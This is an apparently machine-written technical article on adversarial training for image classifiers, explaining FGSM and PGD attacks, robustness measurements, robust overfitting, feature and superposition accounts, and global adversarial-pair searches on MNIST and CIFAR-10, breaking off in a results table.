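# Adversarial Training on Local Examples and Robustness to Non-Local Attacks

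## Adversarial examples, local attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. An ordinary image classifier can label new photographs accurately and still fail when someone shifts every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Throughout training, the method searches for the small changes to the training images that most harm the network's performance, and trains the network to label the changed images correctly. The search covers only inputs very close to the training images. Researchers disagree about whether the network stays as fragile as before on inputs farther away or gains some protection there too.

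The problem is older than deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces it to work on spam filters in 2004 and earlier. In 2013 the groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks, and Szegedy's group named them "adversarial examples".

### Classifiers, loss and distance

A classifier is a function that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. For a neural network, the input x is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers, and researchers usually scale these to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits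 into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats these numbers as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the predicted label, and that number is the network's confidence. A network that gives 0.98 to "cat" is not necessarily right 98 times in 100.

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong a network with weights θ is on input x when the correct label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Standard training adjusts θ until the average loss over the training set is small.

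An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The size of the change can be measured by L∞ or L2 distance. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x under the chosen measure.

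The usual setting for CIFAR-10 is L∞ with ε = 8/255. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call it the most common, and Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still used it as the standard budget in November 2026. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move all 3,072 values at once, each by up to eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. L∞ and L2 rank changes differently. If values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing a single value from 0 to 1 has length 1 under both distances, which is far outside the L∞ ball. Changing every value by 8/255 stays inside that ball but has a larger L2 length, about 1.74. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither distance matches human perception perfectly.

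### Local attacks

Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, define the local attack problem as follows. Take an input x with correct label y and a trained network f. Find an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. A predicted label either flips or stays put, which gives a search no slope to climb, so attackers maximise the loss instead:

x* = the x′ that maximises L(θ, x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

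The attack succeeds if the model labels x* incorrectly. Hu and colleagues call it local because it searches only inside a ball around a given input, which in practice comes from the training or test set. The attack also needs the correct label y, so it cannot examine regions without labelled inputs.

Most of the attacks discussed here are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, weights and any defence. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the loss changes as each input value changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. Assuming white-box access is generous to the attacker, but NIST says the purpose is to test a system against the worst case.

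The simplest white-box attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once, then adds ε to each input value whose increase would raise the loss and subtracts ε from the others. These small changes work because they add up. If a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in its worst direction shifts the score by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m, as much as moving 96 average inputs across their whole range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same effect to occur. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with a large ε of 0.25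 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the changed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

In a network the gradient can change direction inside the ball, and one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs like this:

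1. Start from a random point in the ε-ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, keeping the label y fixed.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the point has left the ε-ball, bring it back. Under L∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of its original, and an image must also stay within the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then look at the label.

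Steps 2 to 4 can be written as xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π returns the point to the ball. Despite "descent" in the name, an untargeted attack like this one increases the loss.

PGD can stop at a local peak in the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points in the ε-ball around each of a handful of test images. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This evidence does not apply to points outside the ε-ball.

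The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the nearest adversarial example rather than the highest loss at a fixed distance. It does this by minimising the size of the change to the input plus a penalty for failing to fool the network.

### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-altered images, which cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Resistance to FGSM turned out to be a weak guarantee. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger ε, networks trained this way overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Their remedy was to state the goal without reference to a particular attack:

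min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the local attack, and the outer minimum is training. If the loss is small even at the worst point of the ball, no change within the ball can fool the network. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so in practice the guarantee is an aspiration. The training loop is:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels from the training set.
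2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently stands.
3. Give each altered image the label of the image it came from.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Adjust the weights by a small step that lowers this loss.
6. Take the next batch and attack afresh, since the changed network has different weak points.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst image would change if the weights did. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but the adversarial loss falls steadily when people use the shortcut, which is the argument for using it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, so each weight update required seven additional gradient computations.

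Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated ε. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training, and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Many papers instead report an attack rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Jung and Szyller count only attempts on inputs that the network classifies correctly without an attack. By that measure, PGD succeeded against the 2017 network roughly 48% of the time.

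A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might find mistakes that the current one missed. Researchers therefore now tend to report results under AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. In the comparison by Salvatore and colleagues, a standard network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%, while one of the strongest robust networks reached a robust accuracy of 71.07%. Some other defences come with a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists around a given input. Adversarial training provides no such proof, but *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still ranks it first for robustness measured by attack.

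Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can hide weak spots. Jung and Szyller gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images a false label, choosing images near a boundary between classes, and then trained adversarially. Among the images whose false label the network had learned, a local attack restored the true label in 91.10% of cases. The ordinary attack rate on the same network was 36.82%. Because they planted these weak spots, the gap is weak evidence of how many a normal training set would leave.

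### What the training never touches

Adversarial training takes its images and labels from the training set, and the attack generates perturbed images within ε of them. Mądry and colleagues write their objective as an average over the whole distribution of images, but training can only average over the training set. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a perfect solution would therefore secure only the training points, while researchers measure robustness on test images. Training uses neither the test images nor the ε-balls around them.

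CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and their ε-balls of radius 8/255 together fill less than one part in 10^3,689 of the space of possible images. The training objective therefore directly constrains the network on only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, although almost all of the others are noise that no camera would record. Outside the balls, the network's behavior depends on how far the effect of training spreads, because the same weights compute the output for every input.

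### Three meanings of "non-local"

Some attacks search more widely but must still finish close to a test image. AutoAttack varies the search method but searches within the same ball. In some runs, Zhang and colleagues started from a blank grey image, often well outside the ball, but counted a success only if the result ended up within ε of the test image. These attacks look for the same kind of mistake that adversarial training tries to remove. If a ball contains no adversarial example, no search can find one there, so a wider search can only reveal examples that PGD missed.

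An attacker can also start from an input unlike the training data. In the blind-spot attack, Zhang and colleagues slightly change the contrast and brightness of a test image x, giving αx + β with α near 1 and β near 0. People still recognise the picture, and the network still classifies it correctly. They then run an ordinary local attack around the new image, using a ball no larger than before but centred where the training data gives poor coverage. The attack can also start from random noise, but noise has no natural correct label, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as a mistake.

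The most radical version uses no given input. Hu and colleagues search the whole input space for a global adversarial pair, which is two inputs at most ε apart that the network labels differently. The search needs no correct label because the disagreement is itself the failure.

A network might resist every known search for adversarial examples near test photographs, do worse on photographs with altered contrast, and fail completely when the attacker can search anywhere for a pair of inputs. How well adversarial training protects against non-local attacks may therefore depend on the kind of attack.

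### Three views

Hu and colleagues hold that training on local examples leaves the rest of the input space almost undefended, and that networks need training for robustness over the whole space. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, reject that goal because any classifier that gives more than one label on real-valued inputs must switch labels somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. If they are right, every useful classifier fails a fully global test, so failing it is not evidence about adversarial training in particular. The two positions could both be true. A third view is that the protection partly extends beyond the training points, which conflicts with Hu and colleagues' position mainly over how much protection there is. Salvatore and colleagues provide some support for this view. They found that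 a search starting from random noise has to travel further to make a robust network 90% confident in a class than to make a standard network that confident. However, most of the images at which even the robust networks reach that confidence still look like noise to a person.

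## How training on local examples changes a network near its data

In a linear model, the local attack has an exact solution, so we can work out the effect of adversarial training by hand. A two-class linear model computes a score w·x + b and predicts class +1 when the score is positive and class −1 when it is negative. If y is the correct label, the margin is y(w·x + b). The margin is positive when the model is right, and its size is how much the score must change to flip the prediction.

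A change δ to the input shifts the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …). Under L∞ the attacker can set each δᵢ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. The i-th term is lowest at δᵢ = −ε · y · sign(wᵢ), where it equals −ε|wᵢ|. Adding the terms gives:

worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the bias is zero, the input is (0.5, 0.2) with label +1, and ε = 0.1. The margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. The absolute weights add up to 3, so the attack reduces the margin by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, to 0.5, by moving the input to (0.4, 0.3).

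Adversarial training therefore penalizes each unit of weight by ε. Let cᵢ be the average of y·xᵢ over the training set, which measures how well input i agrees with the label. A unit of weight on that input, with the right sign, raises the average margin by |cᵢ| before the penalty. If |cᵢ| is smaller than ε, the weight lowers the average margin under attack, and training pushes it towards zero. Cross-entropy gives more influence to examples near the boundary, so the real threshold is a weighted version of this one. The gain comes from moving weight away from inputs that carry a weak signal. Halving all the weights would not help, since the boundary would stay where it was.

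The penalty ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) does not contain the input x. A linear model uses the same weights for the whole input space, so when training on local examples shrinks them, the model becomes less sensitive by the same amount at every input, including pure noise. A small perturbation can still change the predicted class of inputs very close to the boundary.

Training on local examples can change a flexible network near its data without determining how it behaves farther away. Many networks are piecewise linear, with different effective weights in each piece. Suppose the input is a single number, with one training point at 0 labeled −1, another at 1 labeled +1, and ε = 0.1. The training loss depends only on the network's score from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1. Between those intervals, the score could cross zero once or 101 times without changing the loss. Later sections discuss whether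 real networks behave like this far from their data. Near the data, researchers have measured three changes.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted label changes. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, estimated how far photographs lie from this boundary in two ResNet-50 networks, only one of which had been adversarially trained. They used DeepFool, an attack that approximates the network as linear around the current point, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. They tested 1,000 correctly classified validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

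The average L2 distance to the decision boundary, as estimated by DeepFool, was 0.209 for the standard network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one, about 17 times as far. Both figures are upper bounds because DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary point, but those misses could explain the gap only if DeepFool overestimated the distance far more for the adversarially trained network. Neither network had trained on these images, so the extra distance extends beyond the training points.

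DeepFool also needed fewer steps on the robust network, with a median of two compared with four on the standard network. Rahmati and colleagues attribute this to a flatter boundary and a network that is closer to linear. They found a further sign of flatness when they compared attacks that use only the predicted label. GeoDA, which is designed for nearly flat boundaries, did about as well as a rival attack on the standard network and clearly better on the robust one.

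### Curvature of the loss

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient with respect to the input and the Hessian matrix H describes how quickly the gradient changes. If H is close to zero, the linear formula applies locally with g in place of the weights, and the worst L∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. If H is large, a point can have a small gradient even though nearby points have large ones.

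Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it on adversarial examples for 20 more passes over the data. They then estimated the eigenvalues of H, which give the curvature in each direction, at 100 random test images and found that the curvature had fallen sharply. The attack results are consistent with this. At ε = 4/255, the original network had a robust accuracy of 38.0% under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, because the slope kept changing and the extra steps made the attack stronger. After the additional training, robust accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so one step was nearly as effective as 20.

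This can be reconciled with the older argument that networks are fragile because they are too linear, if the problem is steepness rather than linearity itself. A linear function with small weights, for example, is hard to attack.

Lower curvature could be a side effect of robustness instead of its cause. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained without adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly, adding a loss term that grows with the change in the gradient over a short step. At ε = 8/255, this raised robust accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. They concluded that the fall in curvature causes the robustness.

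Later measurements complicate that conclusion. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) compares several ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. In the table below, "relative curvature" is the size of the Hessian compared with that of the gradient, and the last column shows robust accuracy under an L2 attack of size 0.2.

| Training | Gradient size | Relative curvature | Robust accuracy |
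|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature design and penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 17.7% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 8.9 | 89 | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature method plus gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 42.7% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli's curvature penalty | 8.9 | 116 | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 45.0% |

Cutting relative curvature to a quarter while leaving the gradient large gained less than two points. Shrinking the gradient gained 22 points, and reducing curvature as well added almost five more. The 2018 penalty also more than halved the gradient, so smaller gradients may account for much of its success. This agrees with the linear formula, in which the slope determines the damage. Low curvature keeps the slope from growing within the ball. However, the attacks in this comparison were weak, and the relative gains might differ at ε = 8/255.

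### Features that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ask what a network is sensitive to. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst δ for each input, and non-robust if it is useful but not robust. In the linear example, an input value whose product with the label averages 0.05 is useful but non-robust, because an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers that average to −0.05.

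Robust and non-robust features both reduce the loss in standard training, so it doesn't favor either kind. Adversarial training favors robust features because the attacker can change non-robust ones so that they count as evidence against the correct label.

Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that photographs contain such features. They took CIFAR-10 training images, picked a random target class for each, and changed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class. They then gave the image the target label. To a person, these look like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog labeled "cat". A new network trained only on this set still classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The small changes must therefore have carried information that also helps identify real images of the target class, such as photographs of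 cats.

The changes might also have leaked a faint trace of robust features into the images. A second version gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

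Crawford's group also measured how adversarial training changes this reliance. For each network under attack, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting points. An attack that also changes the other four networks' answers has presumably altered a feature that they all learned from the data, while one that fools only its target exploits a quirk of that network, which the group calls an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed to alter shared features was 0.38 for standard networks and about four times as large, 1.61, for adversarially trained ones. The L∞ change rose from about 3/255 to 13/255, which is beyond the usual budget of 8/255.

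The robust network still has some quirks. Among successful attacks of size 8/255 on it, about 37% left the other four networks' answers almost unchanged. The figure for the standard network was 0.2%, because at that size an attacker can easily manipulate shared features and doesn't need quirks. The test assumes that separately trained networks learn the same features, and Crawford and colleagues regard attacks on quirks and attacks on shared features as ends of a continuum.

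### The superposition account

In a newer explanation, the weakness comes from how a network stores what it has learned, rather than from non-robust features in the data. A layer with n neurons can represent more than n features, which is called superposition, if each feature corresponds to a direction across many neurons and few features are active at once. More than n directions cannot all be at right angles in n dimensions, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

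When two neurons represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart, the reading for the first feature is a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths of the three features. An attacker who lowers the second and third features by 0.1 each raises this reading by 0.1 without changing the first feature. With hundreds of overlapping features, many small changes add up, much as small changes to pixels do in a linear model.

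Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. When they made the features sparser, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training had the opposite effect. Robust networks stored fewer features per unit and had about half as much interference between features as standard ones. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in full-sized image networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

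The mislabelled-image experiment doesn't show which account is right, because Gorton and Lewis can also explain its result by supposing that the attacks contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on real images. Three other results are more informative.

Superposition can cause fragility by itself. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so the label can be recomputed after any attack. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example. Reducing the number of dimensions, with the task unchanged, made attacks succeed. The input changes found by PGD closely matched those predicted from the overlap between features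 (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

In image classifiers, the match was weaker. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes were compressed into two dimensions, overlap in the final layer predicted how an attack affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Earlier layers may contain superposition that this test does not measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary.

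A network can evidently become more robust while storing more features, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. This is the strongest evidence against a simple superposition account, because adversarial training should always reduce superposition if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They estimated the effective number of features in networks of many sizes from how evenly activity spreads over the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. On easy two-class tasks, adversarial training raised this number, at most doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it often reduced the number by up to 60%, though wide networks could still gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their features while late layers gained up to four times as many. These counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder,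 and Bereska and colleagues advise using them only for comparison.

Non-robust features do not explain all adversarial examples either. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not four related networks, then trained new networks on these examples with the target labels. The new networks did no better than guessing on real test images, with 11.3% accuracy for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones, so the attacks had worked without carrying useful information about the target class.

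Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to join the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training discards fragile features, which leaves fewer to store and so less overlap. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped only the weak ones, all 70 of them, at all four sparsity levels. Standard training dropped none at the two highest levels. But the set-up made this outcome likely. The strong features had 30 times the amplitude of the weak ones, and by the settings given, the attack could move an input by about 0.9 or more, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2, so a network could hardly have kept the weak features. The proposal also fits poorly with Bereska and colleagues' finding that the number of features grew in some networks.

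Current evidence favors fragile features over superposition as a description of what adversarial training removes from image classifiers. Superposition has been shown to cause fragility in small models and may contribute to it in large ones. Nobody has yet reduced superposition alone in a full-sized network and checked whether the network became more robust.

### Robust overfitting

The changes described so far appear on both training and test images, but not equally. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, ran PGD training on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data and tracked robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. On test images, it peaked at 56.8% just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then fell to 48.6%. Robustness on the training images kept improving during this decline, a pattern they named robust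 overfitting. In ImageNet networks at ε = 4/255, continued training lowered robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this problem on CIFAR-10, where clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%. More and more of what the network learned about the ε-balls around training images did not carry over to the balls around new images. This differs from the failure of one-step training, which a stronger attack exposes even on the training images.

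The first remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point and got a robust error of 46.9% on a smaller network, close to the lowest value reached during its training, 46.7%. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly better, so part of the field's apparent progress had come from when people stopped training. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Wider networks were more robust overall, but their robustness declined in the same way. Only early stopping combined with 500,000 extra images, labelled by a standard classifier, gave a clear improvement, with a robust error of 40.2%.

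Later work traced the decline to specific parts of the training procedure. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to labels that assign all the probability to one class, which the network memorises even for ambiguous images. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021), training on only the higher-quality half of the images almost eliminated the decline, although less data normally makes overfitting worse. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that replacing the function each neuron applies with a less sharply curved one largely prevents the decline. *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (2022) avoids the sharp drop by using "inverse" adversarial examples, which are images changed to make the correct label easier to predict.

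Newer adversarial training methods can train for longer before test robustness falls, because they vary the training images more or add a penalty that favours flat regions of the loss. Plain PGD training still loses test robustness when it runs too long. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows this on CIFAR-10, where the effect is mild at ε = 2/255 and more severe at larger perturbation budgets.

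## The case that the rest of the input space stays undefended

Robust overfitting shows that the protection a network gains around its training images does not reliably extend even to test images from the same source. Images unlike anything in the training set might gain less still. Hu and colleagues go further, claiming that adversarial training offers "none or little defense" against an attacker who can search anywhere in the input space.

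Nothing in the training loss rewards good behavior outside the ε-balls. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) made the same point in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* and added that adversarial examples often lie just beyond the edge of the ball. They suspect the cause is the demand for high confidence. Adversarial training pushes the network to be sure of the correct label even at the worst point in the ball, but that certainty cannot sensibly extend outwards, since a "2" that changes gradually into a "7" must stop being a "2" somewhere. When they blended one test digit into another, an adversarially trained network was confident along the whole path, including on blends that looked like neither digit.

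Like ordinary adversarial training, the remedy proposed by Stutz and colleagues uses only examples from inside the balls. They train on adversarial examples whose target labels become more uniform with distance from the original image. At distance d, the correct class gets a weight of (1 − d/ε)^ρ, and all the classes share the rest equally. With ρ = 10, that weight is 0.35 at a tenth of the radius and 0.001 at half of it. The network then rejects any input on which its confidence is low. If rejecting an input counts as resisting an attack, this network resisted larger L∞ changes and attacks under other distance measures better than one given ordinary adversarial training, even though it was trained only on L∞ examples. Training on local examples can therefore change how a network behaves outside the balls. If Stutz and colleagues are right, ordinary adversarial training leaves those regions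 exposed because of the labels it uses inside the balls, and different labels would help.

### A test that needs no labels

Most of the input space has no correct labels for a local attack to use. Hu and colleagues therefore search for global adversarial pairs, which are inputs x₁ and x₂, anywhere in the input space, such that

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε and f(x₁) ≠ f(x₂)

If two inputs are too alike to deserve different labels, at least one of the network's answers must be wrong, and it doesn't matter which. Finding a pair is a maximization problem like the one in a local attack, except that both inputs can move:

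maximize L(f(x₁), f(x₂)) over x₁ and x₂, subject to ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε

L is large when the network's outputs for the two inputs differ greatly. Hu and colleagues suggest using the maximum of L over the input space as a rough measure of global robustness. The highest value found by a search is only a lower bound on that maximum.

The assumption that nearby inputs deserve the same label can fail. A handwritten digit may be so close to halfway between a 4 and a 9 that a tiny change determines which it is. *DeepSafe* (2017), which presents a method for verifying networks, called this condition naive because it is inefficient to check and does not hold at legitimate boundaries between classes.

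The condition also ignores whether the labels are correct, so a network that classified every input as a cat would have no global adversarial pairs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists three common ways to score robustness, and this is the only one that doesn't use the true label.

### Global PGD, step by step

Global PGD turns the local attack into a search for pairs by holding each input still in turn while it attacks the other:

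1. Take an image as x₁, and make x₂ by adding random noise of at most ε to each value.
2. Hold x₂ still and look up the label that the network predicts for it.
3. Run PGD on x₁ as if that were its correct label, keeping x₁ within ε of x₂.
4. Swap the roles. Hold the new x₁ still and run PGD on x₂ against the label predicted for x₁, keeping x₂ within ε of x₁.
5. Record the pair, which counts as a success if the two labels differ.
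6. Return to step 2 with the updated pair.

Suppose an input is a single gray value, the network classifies values below 0.5 as "dark" and values above it as "light", and ε = 0.1. Both inputs start at 0.23. PGD moves x₁ as far from "dark" as it can, to 0.33, and then moves x₂ to 0.43. In the second round x₁ reaches 0.53, which the network classifies as "light". The attack now tries to move x₂ away from "light", but x₂ is already 0.1 below x₁, so it stays at 0.43 and the two labels differ. Every later round ends with the same two values. In a real image, with hundreds or thousands of values, the pair can also move along the boundary to places where the network's output changes more sharply.

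The two inputs never end a round more than ε apart, but no constraint keeps either one near the starting image, so small steps can take the pair far from it. In one round, x₁ can move to a distance ε from x₂, and x₂ can then move to ε beyond x₁. This shifts x₂ by 2ε, as when it went from 0.23 to 0.43. Hu and colleagues set ε to 0.005 on CIFAR-10, which allows a drift of up to 0.01 per round and 1.0 over 100 rounds. That is the full pixel range, enough to turn a black image white. On MNIST, where they set ε to 0.1, five rounds are enough. These distances are upper limits, since a real path changes direction.

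The published pseudocode keeps each input within ε of the other but never clips either to the valid pixel range. If the experiments followed it exactly, some of the recorded pairs may not have been valid images. The risk is greatest on MNIST, where 100 rounds allow a drift of 20 times the full pixel range.

### Sampling guided by extreme values

Global PGD always moves to increase the loss, so the pair can get stuck at a local peak, where every nearby move lowers the loss, even if a much higher peak exists elsewhere. The random noise that restarts each PGD run is at most ε, so it helps only with small peaks. Hu and colleagues therefore propose a second method, extreme-value-guided Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling (GEVMCMC), which samples at random but selects high-loss pairs more often.

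It relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. Suppose someone draws a large batch of samples, keeps only the largest value, and repeats this many times. A classical theorem says that if the distribution of these maxima settles into a stable form, it belongs to one of three families, which share a single formula. Applied to the largest loss in a batch of pairs, the formula gives the probability that this loss is at most l:

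F(l) = exp(−(1 + ξ(l − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

The number μ sets the location of the distribution, σ its spread and ξ its shape. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(l − μ)/σ)). Hu and colleagues estimate the three numbers from the largest losses found so far, then try to draw pairs whose losses follow the fitted distribution. After a warm-up with global PGD, each round works as follows:

1. Propose 59 new pairs near the current one. For each, draw a midpoint from a bell-shaped distribution around the current midpoint, stretched in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Then place the two inputs ε/2 to either side of the midpoint in every pixel value, usually with the signs that the gradient suggests.
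2. Keep the proposed pair with the highest loss.
3. Update the fitted distribution.
4. Decide at random whether to move to the proposed pair, with a probability that depends on how likely its loss is under the fitted distribution, compared with the current loss.

If the proposed loss is 0.4 times as likely as the current one, the method moves with probability 0.4, adjusted for proposals that are easier to make in one direction than the other. It can therefore accept a lower loss for a while. The distance limit applies only between the two inputs, so their midpoint can go anywhere. The method can therefore leave one peak and climb a higher one, although it is not guaranteed to do so.

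GEVMCMC usually found pairs with a higher loss than global PGD did. Starting from test images, it did so in 80 of 100 runs on the adversarially trained MNIST network and in 74 of 100 on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The exception was the standard CIFAR-10 network, where it did so in only 12 of 100. The two methods have almost identical attack rates, though, so the case against adversarial training does not depend on GEVMCMC, the more complicated of the two.

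### The experiment

For MNIST, Hu and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG16, an older and much larger image network. They added an eleventh class, "meaningless", to each training set so the network didn't have to label noise as a truck or a cat. This class contained 6,000 random noise images for MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, a tenth of the number of original training images. The standard networks reached 99.43% accuracy on MNIST and 94.25% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training with 30-step PGD then continued for another 40 passes over the data on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, giving equal weight to clean and attacked images.

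The global attacks started from 100 test images and, separately, from 100 noise images. Each search ran for 100 rounds and recorded one pair per round, giving 10,000 pairs for each kind of start. The table shows the attack rates for searches that started from test images.

| Network | Local PGD | Global PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 29.59% | 99.94% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.88% | 99.50% |
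| CIFAR-10, standard | 43.92% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 21.19% | 98.26% |

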